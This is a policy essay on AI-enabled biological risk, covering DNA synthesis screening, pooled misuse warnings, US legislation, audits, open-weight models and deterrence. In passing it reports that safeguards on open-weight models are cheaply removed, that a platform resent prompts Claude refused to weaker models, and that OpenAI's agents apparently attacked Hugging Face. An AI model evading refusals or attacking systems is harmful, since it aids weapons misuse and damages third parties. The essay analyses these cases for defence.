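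A shared system should therefore look for signs that working scientists rarely produce. Giving a false employer is a better sign than knowing a lot about viruses, which is true of every virologist. Harvard's Belfer Center has published a proposal to make DNA sellers report customers who fail a legitimacy check, and to create a central screening system that would catch orders split into fragments. Split orders may be the strongest case for pooling, because fragments ordered from four sellers can each look harmless but fit together into one dangerous gene.

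Some attackers would set off fewer alarms. Steph Guerra, lead author of RAND's strategy, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it cheap and easy to remove the safeguards from open-weight models. No AI company would notice someone running such a model at home. In the invented example, the other two alarms could still bring the chance to 1 in 400, which is a good reason not to build the whole system around chatbots.

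### How long warnings took in 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic's safety software blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The public learned of this on 10 September, when the company published a report on misuse of its models. Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* says the company had shared findings with governments and other AI companies where appropriate, so some of them may have known much earlier.

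The request had come through an intermediary platform that automatically sent prompts Claude refused to other models with weaker safeguards. The company behind one of those models would have seen the prompt but not the refusal, and RAND wants to close that gap. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back with new identities. A four-month delay may be reasonable for a public report, but a warning would have had to reach the other AI companies within minutes to stop the same prompt.

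Such cases are also hard to interpret. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that Anthropic found about 35 potentially worrying research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in its published cases were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether any of them intended harm. With working scientists in particular, several alarms may have the same innocent explanation.

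A different delay followed a computer attack that July. Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, disclosed on 16 July that someone had attacked it. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company discovered on 20 July that its own AI agents had probably carried out the attack, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face had evidence of the break-in and OpenAI had records of its agents' activity, but a week passed after the attack ended before OpenAI discovered the link. Direct contact between the two security teams might have shortened the delay, provided someone at OpenAI had thought to check.

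### Why companies hold back

Privacy is the most obvious obstacle, since people tell chatbots about their illnesses and send DNA sellers their unpublished research. Participants in the Paris workshop held by RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative called for ways for the AI and biosecurity communities to share information while preserving privacy. Each company could turn a customer's details into a code, using a secret key that all the companies share. A central service could then detect when the same code is flagged twice, without seeing the customer's name. But the codes match only if the customer gives the same details everywhere, and the operator Anthropic banned made up new ones. Delivery addresses and payment details may work better, because they are harder to change.

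Competition law can also discourage rivals from exchanging information about customers. If three DNA sellers agree to turn someone away, a court may ask whether they did it for safety or to punish a customer who asked for discounts. Gekker and colleagues suggest setting precise limits on what members may share and excluding commercial matters. In 2015 Congress gave American companies some protection from antitrust and liability claims when they exchange technical signs of a cyber attack. It is unclear whether that protection would cover a list of someone's questions about a biological virus.

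Companies face liability whether they share a warning or stay silent. A scientist who loses her supplier because of a mistaken warning may sue the company that sent it. A company that ignores a correct warning may have to justify that decision after an attack. Gekker and colleagues propose legal protection for people who report in good faith. Such a law should also let the scientist see and correct the record, because otherwise she alone will bear the consequences of the mistake.

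Trade secrets are easier to protect, because an AI company can warn others about a jailbreak without revealing how it trained its model, and a laboratory can report a suspicious login without sharing its sequences. Some companies may still use secrecy as an excuse for not reporting flaws, since a report can be embarrassing even when it contains nothing a competitor could use.

A shared store of warnings would itself attract attackers. If they broke in, they could learn which flaws are still open, what the most capable models can do, which behaviour sets off an alarm and which scientists are under suspicion. Gekker and colleagues want the store to have strong security because a break-in could increase the risks it was meant to reduce. The store should also hold as little data as possible, and its operators can delete alarms that still match nothing after a few months. They can also keep reports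 of flaws and capabilities on a separate system from reports about people. They should check who is sending reports, since an attacker could flood the store with false ones or use it to get a competitor's account closed.

Someone also has to run the system and review what it receives. In *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools*, Berke, Kilian and colleagues (2026) propose a signed record that would follow a design from one tool to the next, so that a DNA seller could check where the design came from and whether anyone had altered the record. They consider the technology ready but worry that no organisation exists to operate the shared system, that the work would fall unevenly on researchers, and that few institutions have the staff to review the records. They advise deciding who will run the system before spending more on the technology.

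The same advice applies to pooled alarms. Before connecting their systems, the companies should work out how many customers their reviewers can properly check in a week and set the alarms to flag about that many. Two reviewers could check the 11 customers in the first invented example, but they would never get through the 10,000 in the version where the alarms depend on one another. They might not reach a real attacker until long after the DNA had arrived.

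## Why voluntary collaboration is not enough

Pooled alarms work only among companies that agree to connect them, and Microsoft could get the DNA screening programs repaired only because their makers wanted to help. Critics of the voluntary approach point out that some sellers never join and that companies drop promises that cost them business. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. States can often do without suppliers that might refuse them, and a new pathogen could spread long before anyone had a remedy. Most critics want laws and public spending as well as collaboration. Others doubt that the danger justifies the cost, or fear that lawmakers will act before anyone knows which rules work.

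### Sellers who do not screen

Jason Gammack, who runs the synthetic DNA company Ansa Biotechnologies, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that responsible sellers have agreed on how to behave but can only ask one another to comply. Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a seller that skips it may win the business. Gammack gives no figures for how often this happens. He also has a commercial interest, since a law requiring screening would impose a cost on his competitors that his company already pays.

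The share of orders that get checked overstates how well the voluntary system works. In an invented example, only the eight largest of 20 sellers screen their orders, but they handle 90% of all orders. A buyer with something to hide who knows which sellers don't screen can order from one of them and avoid any check. Even if he doesn't know and picks a seller at random, there is only a 40% chance (8 ÷ 20) that the seller screens.

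| Invented figures | 8 of 20 sellers screen | 18 of 20 sellers screen |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all orders that sellers check | 90% | About 98% |
| Chance that a seller picked blindly will check the buyer | 40% | 90% |
| Average number of refusals before a blind buyer finds a seller that doesn't screen | 0.6 | 6 |
| Chance that anyone checks a buyer who knows where to go | 0% | 0% |

Getting ten more small sellers to check orders hardly changes the share of orders checked. It makes buying much harder for someone who doesn't know which sellers check, because that buyer now gets six refusals on average, and any of those six sellers could call the police. It has no effect on a buyer who already knows a seller that doesn't check.

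Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, has set its goals for 2030 with that buyer in mind. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) keeps two aims from *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, that more than 80% of companies screen and that attackers are unsure which ones do. It also aims for 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic red-team tests, without much cost or delay for honest customers. If the 90% refers to the sellers that screen, just meeting both targets would still let a buyer who doesn't know which sellers screen get a first order through about 28% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.9). It may also be hard to keep attackers unsure, because once a government certifies sellers, customers need to know who is on the list, and anyone can then work out who isn't.

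### The letter of 3 June 2026

On 3 June 2026, a large group of scientists, technologists and security experts signed an open letter calling for mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening in the United States, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a conservative-leaning think tank, organised the letter with the Institute for Progress. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) contains the text and the signatories' names.

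The signatories include the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, Twist Bioscience and Ansa. Former secretaries of the US Army and Navy also signed, as did the Nobel laureate and protein designer David Baker, and Eric Horvitz and James Diggans from the Paraphrase Project. More surprisingly, so did Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil* and *AI as Normal Technology*.

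The signatories want the law to require companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA, and those that make the machines for producing it, to check both the sequence and the customer before supplying anything. The companies would also have to record orders and sequences, so that investigators can trace a threat that got past the check. These records would help with orders split among several sellers too. The signatories add that people who know their orders are traceable are less likely to misuse them.

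The signatories call the evidence on what AI means for biosecurity today "genuinely mixed", though they think the trend is hard to dispute. They also point out that scientists and governments worried about synthetic DNA for decades before chat models, so people can support screening whatever they think of AI. This is probably why Kapoor and the head of OpenAI could both sign the statement.

The letter proposes no duties for AI companies, such as testing models for biological abilities, keeping safeguards on, reporting flaws or withholding model parameters. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* notes that the cost of screening falls mainly on DNA companies, and describes this as an advantage because it makes agreement easier. Although DNA companies also asked for the regulation, a critic could say that AI executives asked Congress to regulate somebody else's industry.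 A letter with duties for AI models would probably have had fewer signatures. The letter also leaves out foreign sellers and defences such as vaccines. Christine Wormuth, the former Army secretary who now heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), signed it but describes screening as only one of several layers of protection, along with managed access to biological tools.

### What Congress and the White House have done

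The signatories applauded "the legislative efforts currently underway". The main one is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on 29 January 2026. According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group, the bill would give the Secretary of Commerce one year to write binding security rules for anyone who makes and sells DNA or RNA, or the equipment for producing them, including benchtop machines.

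AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the rules would cover every provider selling to American customers, with audits and adversarial testing to check compliance. Fuller red-team exercises, which the Paraphrase Project lacked, could then become routine. The bill also orders a government-wide assessment of who has authority over biosecurity. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) welcome it in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step* because the United States "still lacks clear, accountable oversight for biological risks". In 2022 Sam Weiss Evans had asked for continuing discussion, not more regulation.

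According to *Sam Altman, Dario Amodei urge Congress to guard against AI-enabled bioweapons* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the bill exempts products that are "clearly non-hazardous" and pose no credible threat. Without exemptions, sellers would have to investigate a lot of routine laboratory work. But someone has to decide what is clearly harmless, and a fragment that is harmless alone may be dangerous when joined to others. If sellers also didn't have to keep records of exempt orders, investigators could lose the evidence that the June signatories wanted them to have.

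Congress has not passed the bill. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and a House counterpart, H.R. 10197, has been with the Energy and Commerce Committee since 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The signatories had asked Congress to act this session. By 12 November, NTI was hoping for a combined bill early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce the legislation.

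The White House acted first, issuing a national screening policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline in the president's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check customers, run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the "letters" of DNA) through NIST-verified software, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not run any job that verified software hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use.

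| | White House policy | Senate bill S. 3741 | House bill H.R. 3029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and the suppliers that want their business | Everyone selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to US customers | Nobody |
| How it works | NIST verifies screening software and tests suppliers | The Commerce Department writes rules, with audits and adversarial tests | Industry and other experts develop voluntary standards with government support |
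| Position in mid-November 2026 | Starts in stages, with full force from October 2027 | In committee | Passed by the House in July |

A researcher who breaks the policy can lose funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. But a privately funded laboratory can still buy from any supplier. NTI points out that a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and that a later president could revise the policy. NTI campaigns for a law, but the policy's own terms show that it doesn't cover privately funded buyers.

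Even a US law would not stop a buyer abroad from ordering from a foreign seller that has no American customers. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA providers are in China, and warns that one lax supplier anywhere can undo everyone else's work. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign companies that want American customers would have to screen, and may then screen all their orders. She also describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. In the invented example, this could raise the number of sellers that screen from eight to 18, which would be a large improvement, but the last two could still sell without screening.

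Hopkins also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies shape a rule to suit themselves. When an industry asks for regulation, its largest companies may be able to afford compliance more easily than new competitors. The law could limit this advantage by letting small sellers use shared screening software instead of building their own.

### Promises that competition weakens

Competition also affects the safety promises that AI companies make. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, because a developer that pauses alone may give the lead to a less careful one. But the new policy makes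 an exception for close races, when a pause matters most because every company is tempted to hurry.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. It may still have some effect, since employees and journalists can hold a company to a public promise. But a company that dismissed a critical auditor might face no consequence beyond embarrassment.

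Under the accord, a company can presumably choose its auditor and decide what to do with a bad result. If the law required audits, a regulator could set the auditor's qualifications, demand records and impose a penalty. Gammack wants legally required audits for his own industry, and says that a regulation without audits or consequences is only a voluntary guideline.

The European Union already has such powers over general-purpose AI models. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable models must test them adversarially, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,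 whichever is higher.

These powers are new, and it's too early to judge how the Commission will use them. They may not cover some of the models that biologists worry about. The relevant duties apply to general-purpose models, and a biological design tool that only proposes protein sequences may not count as one. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

An auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedure without noticing that the procedure was poor. An auditor of a biological uplift test has to know enough virology to see what the test left out. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists therefore makes government expertise the basis for all its other recommendations, so that agencies can judge claims about AI without relying entirely on the companies' assurances. Few people know enough about both AI and biology to do this, and the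 companies under audit can usually pay them more than the government can.

### Models that nobody can recall

If the Commission ordered a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, the developer could take the files off its website, but people who had already downloaded them could still remove the safeguards. China's AI companies release more of their models openly. According to ChinaTalk, this makes the models harder to govern through built-in safeguards, and the companies have also done worse at preventing dangerous biological answers.

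A rule about open weights therefore has to take effect before release. The Federation recommends delaying and restricting broad access to abilities that favour attackers, while helping defenders to use AI. Anthropic did something like this voluntarily with Claude Mythos. A law could require developers to test a model for a short list of biological abilities before release, and to keep the weights private if it has them.

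*Governing the AI–biotech convergence*, a January 2026 paper in *EMBO Reports*, gives the main argument against mandatory rules. Trump, Cummings and colleagues think restricting datasets and design tools is increasingly impractical because the tools are becoming cheap and widespread. Strict rules on open-source code could lead people to ignore the law, break up international research and create "safe havens" where scientists work with fewer safeguards. They could also delay new medicines and hardier crops.

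The paper gives no example of a safe haven that arose in this way. The argument is more convincing for a small biological model that a university team could train than for a general-purpose model, because few places could host the huge data centre that a general-purpose model needs. A short list of forbidden abilities would also leave most open research unrestricted.

One question the Federation suggests for policymakers is whether the evidence about a risk will arrive before the risk becomes irreversible. A developer can still release a harmless model after keeping it private for six months, but it can't take back a dangerous model it has already released. This is a reason to demand better evidence before release than afterwards, but not to keep every model private forever, because defenders and poorer laboratories lose something each month that they wait.

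### Attackers whom access controls do not stop

Screening and tiered access work against people who need something from a supplier, but a state can employ its own virologists, make its own DNA and train its own models. RAND's August 2026 strategy tries to address both kinds of attacker. RAND assessed what different groups could do at each step, from the first idea to a finished weapon, and how nine safeguards, or "mitigations", could hinder them. RAND's Steph Guerra says that any single layer can fail, so the nine have to work together to detect, disrupt or deter an attacker.

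The strategy covers three ways AI could help an attacker. A model could give someone the skills or confidence to acquire a known weapon, help them get past controls on materials, or design something that doesn't exist in nature. The second means that AI can weaken safeguards as well as make attackers more capable. For example, an attacker who can't design a new virus might still use a chatbot to write a convincing application to a DNA seller.

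Homeland Security News Wire summarises which measures RAND expects to work against which actors. The nine mitigations have different strengths, but they serve three purposes. In the table, the entries on access controls and on deterring states follow RAND, and the others are rougher inferences from RAND's argument.

| Attacker | Limits on information and materials | Detecting patterns of misuse | Deterrence |
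|---|---|---|---|
| A person with little money or training | May stop him | Useful if he tries several models or suppliers | May work if he expects the police to trace him |
| A skilled or well-funded group | May slow it down, but it can look for a way round | Very important, because the group may still have to buy things | Depends on what the group wants and whether it fears being identified |
| A state | May have little effect | Commercial alarms may see nothing, so intelligence agencies matter more | The main defence |

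Even the weaker attackers need to be detected, because someone who is refused can try elsewhere. In the invented example with 18 screening sellers, six refusals protect nobody if each seller rejects the order without sharing a warning. RAND wants central infrastructure for combining such warnings, and thinks no single organisation can provide it. Monrad and colleagues hold a similar view. They want better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police, and are starting work on contract research companies and automated laboratories, which an attacker might pay to do the experiments.

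Deterrence means persuading a state that an attack would bring it too much harm or achieve too little. The threat of sanctions or retaliation increases the harm the state can expect. Vaccines, good hospitals and early detection reduce the benefit of an attack by helping its victims contain the damage. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* builds a national strategy around this second approach.

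Threats of retaliation depend on knowing who was responsible. In Oregon in 1984, officials did not believe the salmonella outbreak was deliberate. Threats might not deter a state that expected the same confusion, although it would still have to consider whether its victims could contain the disease. Threats also work poorly against a group that wants to die or hopes for chaos.

The 1975 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop biological weapons. Trump and colleagues explain that it is hard to update because all its members, 183 by their count, must agree to any change. They suggest starting with smaller groups of willing states that share standards and warnings, and letting others join later. The states that most need deterring are unlikely to join early, but a coalition could at least close the gaps between its members' suppliers.

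States can also cooperate against terrorists. ChinaTalk proposes adding DNA screening to talks between the United States and China on AI, because it is narrow, fairly easy to verify and places little burden on AI developers. Neither government would have to give up a weapon or reveal how its best models work. This would help against a terrorist who orders DNA from whichever country screens orders less strictly, but it would not address either government's own laboratories.

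### Harm with no quick fix

RAND planned for disasters at least ten times as large as the COVID-19 pandemic, which caused about 7 million confirmed deaths. Guerra finds such events fairly easy to imagine, because the 1918 influenza infected about a third of the world and killed 50 to 100 million people in less than two years. That virus came from nature, so the 1918 pandemic shows how much damage a pathogen can do, but not that a person could make one.

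Disclosure rules and sellers' records can help prevent an outbreak, but if prevention fails, people need tests that identify the pathogen, treatments, and hospitals with room for patients. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense asked the United States to invest in AI for disease surveillance, diagnosis and medical countermeasures in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*. Researchers from the three fields can design these defenses together, but they can't pay for them. A vaccine factory that sits idle between outbreaks makes little money, so governments usually have to pay to keep one ready.

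The same defences would work against natural epidemics, which makes them easier to justify than measures useful only against terrorists. But they cost money and have other drawbacks. Surveillance produces false alarms, as American officials learned from BioWatch, and a government that trusts its defences may neglect prevention. The Federation puts resilience last among its five groups of recommendations, and says that resilience should not excuse risks that someone could have prevented earlier. RAND's strategy covers the steps before an attack, and the Federation's plans for public health and crisis communication begin where that strategy ends.

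Factories and laboratories also need protection from computer attacks. Ransomware in a vaccine plant would be an expensive nuisance in an ordinary year, but in the first month of an epidemic it could delay the only remedy. In the United States, biotechnology has no critical infrastructure designation of its own. *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up* (Starks, 2026) reports that members of both parties introduced a bill in September to make CISA, the country's cybersecurity agency, strengthen biotechnology's protection anyway.

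### Doubts about the danger

Some people think the fear behind the programme is exaggerated. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a study which found that biological agents accounted for 0.02% of recorded terrorist attacks. The anthrax letters of 2001, the best-known American case, killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, who did not need AI. The one large randomised trial of beginners in a laboratory found no clear benefit from AI on the core tasks. Trump and colleagues, relying on a National Academies report, add that scarce data, the complexity of biology and the need for experiments still limit what AI can do.

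Unlike the sceptics, however, they conclude that governance should be in place before these limits disappear. A count of attacks also gives a thwarted letter bomb the same weight as a pandemic, so it is a poor measure of the largest possible harm. Supporters of new rules base their case on that harm, which has never happened, and sceptics are entitled to ask how likely it is.

A calculation with invented figures shows why the two sides find this hard to settle. Suppose a man-made pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage, and a screening law costing $50 million a year would cut the risk of one by a tenth. If the yearly chance of such a pandemic is one in 10,000, the law prevents $100 million of expected damage a year and is worth having. If the chance is one in 100,000, the law prevents only $10 million a year, which is less than it costs. Nobody can tell which probability is right from a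 history with no such pandemic in it. RAND argues that waiting until the threat is undeniable means waiting too long. That may be true, but the same argument could be used for any expensive precaution against any imagined disaster. It is a better argument for measures that are cheap or useful anyway than for a ban on publishing biological models.

Buyers also bear some of the burden. A university that could lose its funding because one researcher bought from the wrong company may forbid purchases that the policy allows. NIST's order for smallpox diagnostics had to go through extra checks, and a small laboratory with the same purpose might have given up. Monrad and colleagues accept this concern, and one of their conditions for success is low cost and little delay for honest customers. Most flagged orders are probably innocent, so a badly designed rule would mainly inconvenience legitimate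 researchers.

### Practice first or law first

The House Science Committee prefers voluntary standards to legal requirements. *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act*, the committee's document on H.R. 3029, describes the bill as strengthening biosecurity "without regulation", through standards that industry and others help to write. The strongest argument for developing standards first is that a law can require only what engineers know how to do. If Congress had written a screening method into law in 2022, it would have chosen one that the Paraphrase team later defeated with free software. The makers of the screening tools had a first repair within two weeks, while the White House took more than a year beyond its own deadline to write a policy.

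A rule can also require something before the means to comply exist. An earlier federal standard was due to change on 13 October 2026 to require sellers to screen sequences by what they do as well as by what they resemble. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, pointed out 11 days beforehand that the promised guidance had not appeared. No software could reliably determine what a sequence does either, so a conscientious seller could hardly have known whether it was complying.

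It is hard to argue that voluntary DNA screening needs more time. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the subject back to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Private companies had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, and government and industry have since built on it in a series of reactive steps. Experts have therefore had about 20 years of practice, and many of the companies that do the screening are asking for a law. The case for waiting is stronger for AI models, because researchers still disagree about how to measure uplift. A law that set a pass mark today might favor models that do well on tests but are no safer in use.

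Trump and colleagues see a more general problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young, nobody knows enough about its effects to regulate it well, and once they do, too many people depend on it. AI makes this worse by leaving less time to think. Trump and colleagues recommend rules that officials review regularly and can replace one part at a time, much as scientists revise an experimental protocol.

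They would divide the work between "hard law", which binds people and punishes violations, and "soft law", such as professional codes and voluntary standards. Hard law suits well-understood dangers, such as the development of biological weapons. Soft law is quicker to write and change, and they consider it more effective for new technologies. They claim that voluntary standards can cover more of an industry than compulsory ones, but also that voluntary standards don't reach everybody who matters. The evidence on DNA sellers fits the second claim better. They also list the United States among countries with legally binding screening requirements, although even the policy of November 2026 binds only people who take federal money.

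Their paper and the Federation's report agree on a good deal. Trump and colleagues want equal attention to preventing harm, detecting it, delaying risky uses until someone has assessed them, and responding afterwards. The Federation's five groups of recommendations cover similar ground in more practical terms:

- better tests of AI systems, with monitoring after release
- controls on the models themselves, including security, access and incident reports
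- independent review and human control where institutions use AI for dangerous work
- measures that help defenders more than attackers
- preparation for the times when prevention fails

Trump and colleagues differ most from the Federation on what has to come first. They emphasise flexible rules and wide consultation, while the Federation starts with officials who understand the technology. The Federation's order seems right, because somebody competent has to change a flexible rule. The Federation also asks policymakers to say which evidence would change their minds, which would have improved the arguments on both sides of the June letter.

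NTI's proposed law would split the work in a similar way. Congress would require screening, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules and review them every two years, and NIST would test the software, including on sequences designed by AI. If someone found another way round the screening programs, officials could change the test without another vote in Congress. The White House policy already gives NIST much of this job, but only "subject to the availability of funding", so a budget cut could leave nobody to update the rules.
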